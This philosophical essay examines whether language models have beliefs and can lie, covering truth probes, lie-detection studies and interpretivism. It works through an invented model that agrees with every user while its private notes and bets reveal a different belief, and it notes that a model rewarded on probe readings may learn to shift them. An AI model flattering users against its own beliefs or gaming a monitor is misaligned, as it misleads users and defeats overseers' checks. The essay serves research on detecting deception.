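Representationalism makes it easy to describe a lie, such as when Joe's belief box contains "there is beer in the fridge" but he tells his guest there is none. Dispositionalists have to explain why the denial doesn't count against his having that belief, whereas representationalists treat it as only an effect of his beliefs and desires.

Representationalism can also more easily allow that a speaker who denies p in every context still believes it. Such a speaker could have p in the belief box and use it only to work out which denials will sound convincing. But Fodor required a genuine representation to influence behaviour in ways that fit ordinary reasoning, so a trace of p that never affects anything isn't a belief on his view either. Representationalism and dispositionalism therefore disagree less about the permanent denier than they first appear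 to.

Small changes in a prompt can change a language model's answers, which suggests to some critics that it has no stable beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that what a model says can differ from what it believes. It might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because of that goal. Its changing answers would then be a sign of lying. This is only a possibility, and to confirm it researchers would have to find the stable belief inside the model.

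### Representations in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations in general is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but probes could use the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

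The activations might have contained only a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to work out the board for itself. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model was therefore using the board information that the probe had found. However, later research suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb.

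Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some evidence of such dispositions, since they break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. It is unclear whether a representation is a belief if it guides what a model does under one prompt but not another.

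Some of these doubts matter more for honesty than others. Employees take many of their goals from a manager and still have beliefs, and a person who forgets each day's events can still lie. Sensitivity to prompts is a more serious problem, because a developer who wants to know whether a model is lying to customers about a drug needs a state that guides the model both when it talks to customers and when it draws up a treatment plan.

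Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time settling the matter than philosophers who rely on behaviour, because researchers have full access to a model's internals. Chalmers proposes an ambitious use of this access called propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of belief. His central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system that lists these attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

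With a reliable log, a developer could check a model's honesty by comparing what it said with what the log listed as its beliefs. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers's review of current methods shows that each supplies only part of what the log needs:

- Ordinary probes can detect a proposition, but researchers have to train a new one for each proposition, using examples for which they know the answer.
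- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, can find unexpected ones without labels. They mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions.
- A model's written reasoning comes in complete sentences, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer.

Truth probes look for a general mark that the model gives to any sentence it takes to be true, so researchers do not need a separate probe for each proposition.

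### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) sets out four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the beliefs that researchers decode to be mostly true on questions that the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, given what the model had read, but reasonableness is much harder to test. To test accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, so they can't use "humans have free will".

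Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. The same decoding method should work when "and" or "or" joins two sentences.

The uniformity condition requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. A pattern that marked truth in sentences about cities but falsehood in sentences about numbers would fail. The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it generates text.

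The uniformity condition concerns whether researchers can find a model's beliefs, not what belief is. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth this way, but they want uniformity because it would let researchers decode beliefs about questions to which nobody knows the answer. The accuracy condition also requires care in research on honesty, because the most informative cases are those in which the model is mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope to extend the method to false ones.

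Use comes closest to the representationalist's idea of belief, and it is the hardest to test. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two will write very different things.

### How a truth probe works

A linear truth probe turns a list of activations x into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

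Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A large positive total gives a number close to 1, which means "true".

To choose θ and b, researchers need statements already known to be true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made theirs by filling in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y". They ran each statement through a model and recorded the activations at the closing punctuation mark, where earlier tests suggested the model stored information about the whole statement.

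Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but an invented model with two is enough to show the method. Suppose that it produces these activations:

- "Paris is in France" gives (0.9, 1.6), and "Tokyo is in Japan" gives (1.1, 1.4). Both are true, and their average is (1, 1.5).
- "Paris is in Japan" gives (−0.8, −1.4), and "Tokyo is in France" gives (−1.2, −1.6). Both are false, and their average is (−1, −1.5).

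The simplest choice for θ is the true average minus the false average, which is (2, 3). The two averages are equally far from zero on opposite sides, so b can be 0. If a new statement, "Rome is in Italy", gives (1, 1.5), its total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5, and σ(6.5) is about 0.998. If "Rome is in Japan" gives (−1, −1.5), its total is −6.5, and σ(−6.5) is about 0.002.

On a graph of the two activations, the points where the probe is undecided form a straight line, and θ is perpendicular to it. With more activations, the line becomes a hyperplane. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the direction perpendicular to this hyperplane as the "truth direction".

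Marks and Tegmark use the name "mass-mean probing" for the method of subtracting averages. A more common method, logistic regression, adjusts θ until the probe separates the training examples as well as possible. This can tilt θ away from the direction that represents truth if another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate at classifying statements, but the directions from mass-mean probing had more effect on what the model wrote.

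### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on labels depends on people who already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the knowledge inside a model, as distinct from its output, without using labels. They wanted to do this even for questions that people can't answer reliably.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and attaches each answer in turn, which gives a pair of texts x⁺ (yes) and x⁻ (no). The two texts differ in the word at the end as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. It then searches for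 the θ and b that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises a pair of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to 0. If a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

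Burns and colleagues tried this on six models, which are now very old, and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the questions. On the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. They also tried starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This misled one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if the model had kept an accurate representation while its answers got worse.

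But a low loss doesn't show that the probe has found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that many other properties satisfy the same rule. Let C(x) mean that people commonly believe x. For any probability function,

$$\Pr(x \wedge C(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg C(x)) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore be perfectly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related criticism that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not reflect knowledge either. The loss is also lower for extreme answers. A probe can reduce it by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the model is, so the method can't measure degrees of belief.

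### The problem with "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on sentences containing negations. They first rebuilt the probes of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which learned from thousands of labelled statements on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. On the model LLaMA 30b, the rebuilt probes classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, although they had been trained only on other subjects. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

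Burns and colleagues' method did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple sentences and their negations. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was only 50–57%, and 50% was the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave nearly every positive sentence a value close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a value close to 0, regardless of whether the sentence was true.

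A score of 37% is more revealing than 50%, because a probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. These probes must have picked up a feature that tends to go with truth in positive sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest one such feature, close association, as between Beijing and China.

This could happen in the invented two-number model if its first number represented truth and its second represented association. Rome and Italy are closely associated even if the sentence contains "not".

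| Statement | Activations | True? | Probe trained without negations | Probe trained with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | (1, 1.5) | yes | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Rome is in Japan | (−1, −1.5) | no | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Rome is not in Japan | (1, −1.5) | yes | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Rome is not in Italy | (−1, 1.5) | no | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The original probe, with θ = (2, 3), gives more weight to association than to truth, so it gets both negated sentences wrong. If the training data include equal numbers of positive and negated sentences, association is as common among true sentences as among false ones, so it cancels out. The averages for true and false sentences become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), θ becomes (2, 0), and the new probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

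Marks and Tegmark included negated statements in their data for this reason. They also checked that their probes weren't simply detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were correlated at −0.63 among negated statements about cities, so a probe for likely text would have done badly on them.

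Model size also mattered. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was the opposite of the one for "x is smaller than y". In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, a single direction worked for both. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of factual statements along a line.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler trained probes on simple facts in positive and negated form, as Marks and Tegmark had done, and also applied them to lies that the models produced themselves. The failure on negated sentences is therefore best seen as a flaw in early probes and their training data, not as evidence that language models have no representation of truth. But the general worry remains that a probe can learn any property that correlates with truth in its training data,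 and negation is only the easiest case to check.

### Testing probes on characters who deny the facts

Bürger also ran a much harder test in 2026 with von Klinski and colleagues. They asked whether probes would still recognise a falsehood when a model was playing a character who believes it. They wrote prompts for 15 characters. Five have real-world counterparts, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, including a wizard from Harry Potter's Britain, and five from the history of science, including a medieval physician who favours bleeding. The prompts described the character but didn't tell the model what to say about particular facts.

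Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the character and once as the default assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. An automated judge kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly contradicted in character. One of the researchers then checked the results by hand.

The study scores probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen truthful answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two truthful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The truthful answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every truthful one.

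In the first test, the researchers gave each probe the answers along with the prompts that produced them. Most of the earlier probes scored well on Llama, between 0.86 and 0.94. But every truthful answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which kind of prompt came before the answer.

The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. In this shared-prompt test, one text has the staunch conspiracy theorist say that the Moon landing was real, and the other has the same character say it was faked. The score of one probe, trained on a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The transplanted text probably did not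 cause these drops, because the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 in a control test where both answers followed the assistant's prompt instead.

To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: the model plays a game in which false answers earn points, so by the final round a false answer is more likely than a true one.
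- Persona belief: the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and tells the model that its reply may agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong answer as "[11]".

These are some of the results on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
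|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

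The earlier probes had the most trouble with the compliance test. On Llama, all but one tended to rank the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. The exception scored 0.956, but it got the order completely backwards on persona belief, so it almost certainly wasn't tracking truth. Some earlier probes passed the compliance test on the Gemma models.

The researchers' own probe is an ordinary linear probe with different training data. They trained it on positive and negated facts, and on questions accompanied by an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, one prompt instructs the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data label "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive, although "No" follows the instruction and is almost certainly what the model would write. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood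 would get these examples wrong.

Von Klinski and colleagues had trained the probe to ignore obedience and likelihood, so they weren't surprised that it passed those tests. Its score of 0.976 on the shared-prompt test is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. On Gemma 3, however, it scored 0.900 on the shared-prompt test, below the 0.934 of the probe trained on pairs of replies. It did worst with fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models may have been trained on so much text about these characters' worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

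The results also show that passing the three tests isn't enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all of them, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. A factor the tests don't cover must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that more such factors exist, some of which might affect their own probe. They tested only single replies, and no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

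### Is the truth direction a belief?

Even a probe that passed every test of this kind might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong. When the uncle says that a price will rise, the nephew predicts a fall. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own. Likewise, a probe could extract accurate answers from a model's activations even if the model never uses those answers.

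Levinstein and Herrmann draw on three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for representations in neural networks. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Studies of truth probes provide plenty of evidence that activations carry the information, but much less about misrepresentation, because the researchers, including von Klinski and colleagues, mostly use facts that the models know.

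Questions that a model consistently gets wrong would help separate its beliefs from the facts. Chalmers suggests that if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it probably has a false belief. Suppose a model tells everyone, with nothing to gain, that a river flows north when the river flows south. A probe for the model's beliefs should mark "the river flows north" as true. If the probe marked it as false, researchers would need to find out whether the probe was detecting something more accurate than the model's belief, or whether the model believed the right answer but gave the wrong one.

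The best evidence that a model uses a representation comes from changing the representation and seeing how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Activations at the end of the statement strongly influenced whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". In later experiments, they altered activations so that models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

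These experiments show that the representation affects how a model labels statements. Belief has a wider role than this, and Chalmers describes an experiment that comes closer to testing that role. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state guided some of the inferences one would expect from a belief, but not others.

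The most useful experiment for studying honesty would involve a model that seems to be lying. The sales assistant, for example, might tell customers that a dangerous drug is safe but leave it out of treatment plans. Researchers could alter the state that appears to represent the danger so that it represents the drug as safe. If that state is the model's belief, the model should start including the drug in its plans and stop inferring that patients need a warning. Its statements to customers might not change, because it was already calling the drug safe. If only its answers to true-or-false questions changed, the state would look more like part of the mechanism for answering such questions. Even a positive result would need checking, because the edit may also alter other features.

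A truth direction also differs from a belief in that it isn't about any particular subject, such as a drug or a river. It marks whatever statement the model is processing, so it is more like the belief box than a sentence inside it. To learn whether the model believes that the drug is dangerous, a researcher has to show it that sentence and read the mark. The model may have already stored the judgement in its weights, or it may have reached it only on reading the sentence. The mark alone doesn't show whether the model uses the same judgement when it talks to a customer without being shown the sentence.

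### Representationalism and the four requirements

Representationalism meets the requirement of independence more directly than dispositionalism does, because a statement is not part of the belief it expresses or hides. In practice, independence depends on the probe. A probe that responds to whether the model followed its instructions is partly measuring the statement, and it could classify a lie as honest when the model was instructed to lie. Researchers therefore have to show that the probe's reading stays the same when they vary the statement's wording, its likelihood, and whether it follows the prompt.

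In mixed cases, representationalism allows verdicts that dispositionalism rules out. A system could store both p and not-p and use each on different occasions, so Geraldine could have two contradictory beliefs about her son rather than being in between believing and not believing. The account can also explain why a model has no belief on some question by saying that no state with that content plays the right role. But there is no agreed standard for how widely a state must guide behaviour before it counts as a belief, so two researchers could agree about every activation in a model and still disagree about what it believes.

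Whose belief it is depends on which sentence is in the belief box. When a network plays the conspiracy theorist, it might represent that the Moon landing was faked, in which case it has taken on the character's belief, or only that a conspiracy theorist would say so, which is a belief about the character. The high score of von Klinski and colleagues' probe fits the second possibility better, though readings from other probes shift under role-play. Representationalism makes this a question researchers can investigate, but it doesn't settle whether a lie should be judged by the network's beliefs, the Assistant's or the character's.

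The account does best at distinguishing whether training changed what a model says or what it believes. Training that makes a model honest about the drug leaves its internal state as it was, whereas training that teaches it a falsehood changes that state. A developer could tell these apart by examining the state before and after training, but training also alters the weights, so a probe fitted to the old model may misread the new one. This risk is greater if the developer rewards the model based on the probe's readings, because the model may then learn to change those readings rather than what it says. The developer would need to refit the probe to the trained model and test again whether the model uses the state that the probe detects.

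## Interpretivism: belief as the best interpretation

Heddy has boarded up her windows, and we can work out without a probe that she expects a hurricane. For an interpretivist, she has this belief if attributing it to her best explains her behaviour, even if no sentence stored in her head makes that explanation true.

### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson developed the view by imagining an interpreter who meets a speaker and knows nothing about his language, beliefs or desires. In a 1973 article he called her task radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker says "Es regnet" on several occasions when rain is falling. The interpreter could infer that he believes it is raining if she knew what the words meant, or infer what the words meant if she knew what he believed, but at the start she knows neither.

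Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right, by her own standards, about things that are plain to both of them, and that his beliefs are mostly consistent. She can then suppose that he has noticed the rain, and translate his words accordingly. Once she understands much of what he says, she can attribute a mistake to him, as when he says "Es regnet" because a sprinkler has wet the window. Without charity, she could take a sentence to mean almost anything by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker.

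In 1974, David Lewis proposed a version that allows more evidence. Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's starts from every physical fact about a person called Karl and has to "solve for the rest". For a neural network, those facts would include its activations. An interpretivist who follows Lewis can therefore use probes, but only as evidence about which overall interpretation is best.

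### The intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretivism starts from three ways of predicting what someone will do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when we predict a diver's path through the air. From the design stance, we assume that a system's parts will do their jobs, so we expect a jogger's pulse to rise on a hill. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to someone and predict that they will act rationally on them. A programmer takes the intentional stance towards a language model when she supposes that it knows a line of code is faulty and wants the program to run.

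For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from the first two stances but falls into patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended the reality of beliefs against the worry that they are only convenient fictions, arguing that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose ten black squares alternate with ten white ones in a row of 100, except that squares 14 and 62 are the wrong colour. "Alternating tens, with errors at 14 and 62" is much shorter than a list of 100 colours, and the two errors don't destroy the pattern. Similarly, a good attribution of belief sums up a great deal of behaviour in a few words, though some of the resulting predictions are wrong.

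### Beliefs and desires as a package

Dispositionalists also look for patterns in behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein call dispositionalism and interpretivism closely related. The two views differ over what we attribute to a system and what makes the attribution correct.

Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together, whereas a dispositionalist can consider one belief at a time, such as whether Joe matches the stereotype for believing there is beer in the fridge closely enough to have that belief. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. If Joe walks to the fridge, he may believe it contains beer and want beer, or believe it contains milk and want milk. The interpretivist has to test each pair against the rest of what Joe does. Geronimo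 was a problem for behaviourists because he goes to meet his aunt only if he wants to, but interpretivists expect belief and desire to depend on each other in this way.

The package also has to meet a norm of rationality, which requires it to present the system as largely rational, with beliefs that fit together and respond to evidence, and actions that would serve its desires if those beliefs were true. A stereotype, by contrast, describes what believers typically do, which may include typical mistakes. If Joe sits beside the fridge all evening without opening it, it would be a poor interpretation to say that he wants a beer above all else and believes there is one in the fridge, even if he professed both the desire and the belief.

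Interpretivists also keep the focus on observable behaviour, which liberal dispositionalists gave up. On Schwitzgebel's account, the Muscovite's silent condemnation of Stalin's purges counts directly towards his belief. An interpretivist would instead appeal to something an observer could use, such as what he would say if the danger passed.

### A model that agrees with everyone

An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that a model agrees with whatever view its user states. Let p be the claim that vitamin C does not prevent colds. The model agrees with users who assert p and also with users who deny it. Two interpretations could explain this:

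- **Interpretation A:** the model believes p throughout and wants to please its users.
- **Interpretation B:** the model wants to say what is true, but its belief about p changes to match whatever the user says.

Both interpretations fit every conversation perfectly, so the developer needs other evidence. She writes them down before running 20 new tests. In each test, a user states a view and the model agrees. The model then writes private notes that it has been told no user will read, bets points on whether vitamin C prevents colds, or advises a third person who has expressed no opinion.

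In 11 of the tests the user asserts p, and both interpretations predict that the model will go on to act as if p were true. In the other nine the user denies p. A still predicts that the model will act as if p were true, while B predicts the opposite. Suppose that the model acts as if p were true in ten of the 11 tests and in eight of the nine. The results might look like this:

| Test | Number of tests | A predicts correctly | B predicts correctly |
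|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Bets | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Advice to a third person | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 11 |

The whole difference comes from the nine tests on which the interpretations disagree, where A is right eight times and B once. Suppose that, under either interpretation, the model has a one in ten chance of departing from its belief on each test, independently of the others. The results of those nine tests are then more likely under A than under B by a factor of

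$$\frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1}{0.1^8 \times 0.9} = 9^7 \approx 4.8 \text{ million}.$$

Real tests would not be fully independent, so the true factor would be smaller, but a few well-chosen tests can still be decisive. An interpreter could score 20 out of 20 by saying that the model's belief lapsed in exactly the two tests that A got wrong. This would add an exception for each error without helping to predict the next test, so A remains the better interpretation.

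Under A, the model lies when it agrees with a user who denies p, because it says that vitamin C prevents colds while believing that it doesn't. When a user asserts p, the same wish to please leads it to make an honest statement. Under B, the model would always be sincere, because its statement would match what it believed at that moment. It would be gullible, and therefore inaccurate whenever its users were wrong. Even under A, the model may not intend to deceive anyone about vitamin C, since the user already believes the falsehood. It may only want the user to think that it agrees.

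The example also shows an advantage of interpretivism over dispositionalism. A dispositionalist has to separately establish Joe's belief about the beer and his motive for denying it, whereas an interpretivist attributes both in one step and tests them together.

### Objections and replies

A critic could object that charity rules out lies, because an interpreter who has to assume that speakers are mostly right and sincere could treat every lie as an honest mistake or as a truth in unusual words. Interpretivists can reply that charity applies to everything the speaker does. On interpretation B, the model's conversations are sincere, but in eight of the nine tests it wrote notes, placed bets or gave advice contrary to its own belief. Charity therefore favours interpretation A, which makes the model dishonest but far more rational, since its lies serve its wish to please.

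Charity causes more trouble with false beliefs. An interpreter who assumes the model is mostly right by her own standards will tend to attribute her own beliefs to it. If she is wrong about vitamin C and the model sincerely disagrees with her, she may take its honest answer for a lie. Dennett's approach reduces this risk, because on his approach an interpreter attributes the beliefs a system ought to have given the information available to it. If a model was trained mostly on texts containing a popular error, she should attribute that error to the model.

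Another objection is that two packages may fit equally well. Suppose a model recommends a drug. One interpreter says that it is 90% confident that the drug is safe, and that it values a patient's recovery at 1 and harm to a patient at −1. Another says that it is only 10% confident that the drug is safe, but that it wants to harm patients, so the values are reversed. The expected value of recommending the drug is the same for both:

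$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

Both packages therefore predict the recommendation. If the model wants to win bets, offering it one can distinguish them, because only the first package predicts that it will bet the drug is safe. Ties between interpretations usually become rarer as evidence accumulates, just as a coded message is less likely to have several sensible solutions the longer it is.

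Some interpretations might remain tied on all possible evidence. Davidson and Dennett accept this, and conclude that there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett allows that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both could predict well. If interpretations A and B would fit equally well however long the developer went on testing, there would be no fact about whether the model's agreement was a lie. This is surprising, but it may be right for a system whose behaviour is that ambiguous. An interpretivist who follows Lewis can use the model's activations to break a tie that behaviour leaves open.

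On this account, a model can have beliefs even if nobody interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belief to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but someone who says that a country lies on the equator still says something true about its position. Likewise, the model would have acted as if p were true in 18 of the 20 tests whichever interpretation the developer preferred, and even if she had never thought of either.

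A narrower worry is that interpreters may disagree about which interpretation is best because they weigh simplicity and accuracy differently. Millhouse (2021) suggests a stricter standard, on which a system clearly has a pattern if a short computer program can do the interpreting. This standard would count against an interpretation full of special clauses, whoever favoured it. Program length depends partly on the programming language, so interpreters still have some choice, but much less than the worry suggests.

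### Whether language models meet the conditions

For interpretivists, a system has beliefs only if it also has desires. A model could therefore have rich internal representations, as Goldstein and Levinstein think models do, and still have no beliefs, because its behaviour might be too disorganised to interpret as pursuing any goals.

One reason for doubt is that a language model can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of potato chips on a counter and lift it when asked. They add that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments from 2024 in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had models, now very old, play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, can accept or refuse. One model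 made more generous proposals after playing the responder. Another asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that the models could plan around other players.

They consider models' sensitivity to small changes in a prompt a more serious threat. Their suggestion that a model may have stable beliefs and a wish to please has the same form as interpretation A. Another reply is that each session with a model creates a separate agent. If someone asks a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, only the second agent wants to win at chess, and each agent is easy to interpret by itself. This reply would make honesty harder to study. If every session has its own believer, answers from one session can't show that a statement in another was a lie, so the developer would have to run her tests within the session in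 which the model agreed with its user.

Even a coding agent gets its goals from pre-training, fine-tuning, the system prompt and the user, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no clear order of priority among these sources. If the result is a mix of competing tendencies, the model has no single set of desires to pair with its beliefs. They conclude that the question is still open.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder fitted a single number to a capable model's answers. This is the kind of compression that Dennett looks for, so their experiment strengthens the case for belief, at least on narrow questions. But it did not test whether the models had lasting goals. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, argues that even on a generous interpretation, language models have only a limited range of mental states.

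### Coherence norms and credence

Interpretivists expect believers to be largely rational, so it matters whether standards of rationality apply to language models. A toaster is not irrational, because nobody can expect it to be rational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that coherence norms, such as the norm against believing both p and not-p, apply to some models but not to others. They take beliefs to be internal representations and grant for the sake of argument that models have representations, so their view of belief isn't purely interpretivist.

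Hofweber and colleagues begin with the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a defect. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are supposed to help it predict text. A false representation that does this well is not defective, so it isn't a belief. Training text also contradicts itself, so a model could learn it perfectly and still be inconsistent. But if developers fine-tune the model to be truthful, its internal states acquire truth as a further aim. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model with this aim ought to avoid them. They suggest that a camera, or training text chosen for its truth, could give a model the same aim. They acknowledge that human raters may reward what they believe rather than what is true. The same problem arises with the engineer who labels computer code.

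Coherence also applies to credences, or degrees of belief. To measure a model's credence in p, Hofweber and colleagues consider the question "Is it the case that p?" and the probability that the model gives to each possible reply. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

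Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.60 to replies that assent to p, 0.15 to replies that dissent, and 0.25 to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment". Its credence in p is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. The formula leaves out evasions, so they don't lower the result. It also leaves out replies such as "I am certain that p", so that researchers can check separately whether the certainty a model expresses matches its credence.

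Nothing in the formula makes cr(p) and cr(not-p) add up to 1. That is a norm, which a model can break. Hofweber and colleagues defend it with an argument that James Joyce published in 1998, which measures how far credences are from the truth. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the Brier score adds up the squared differences, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. It would do better with 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the facts:

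| | Credences 0.7 and 0.5 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If p is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
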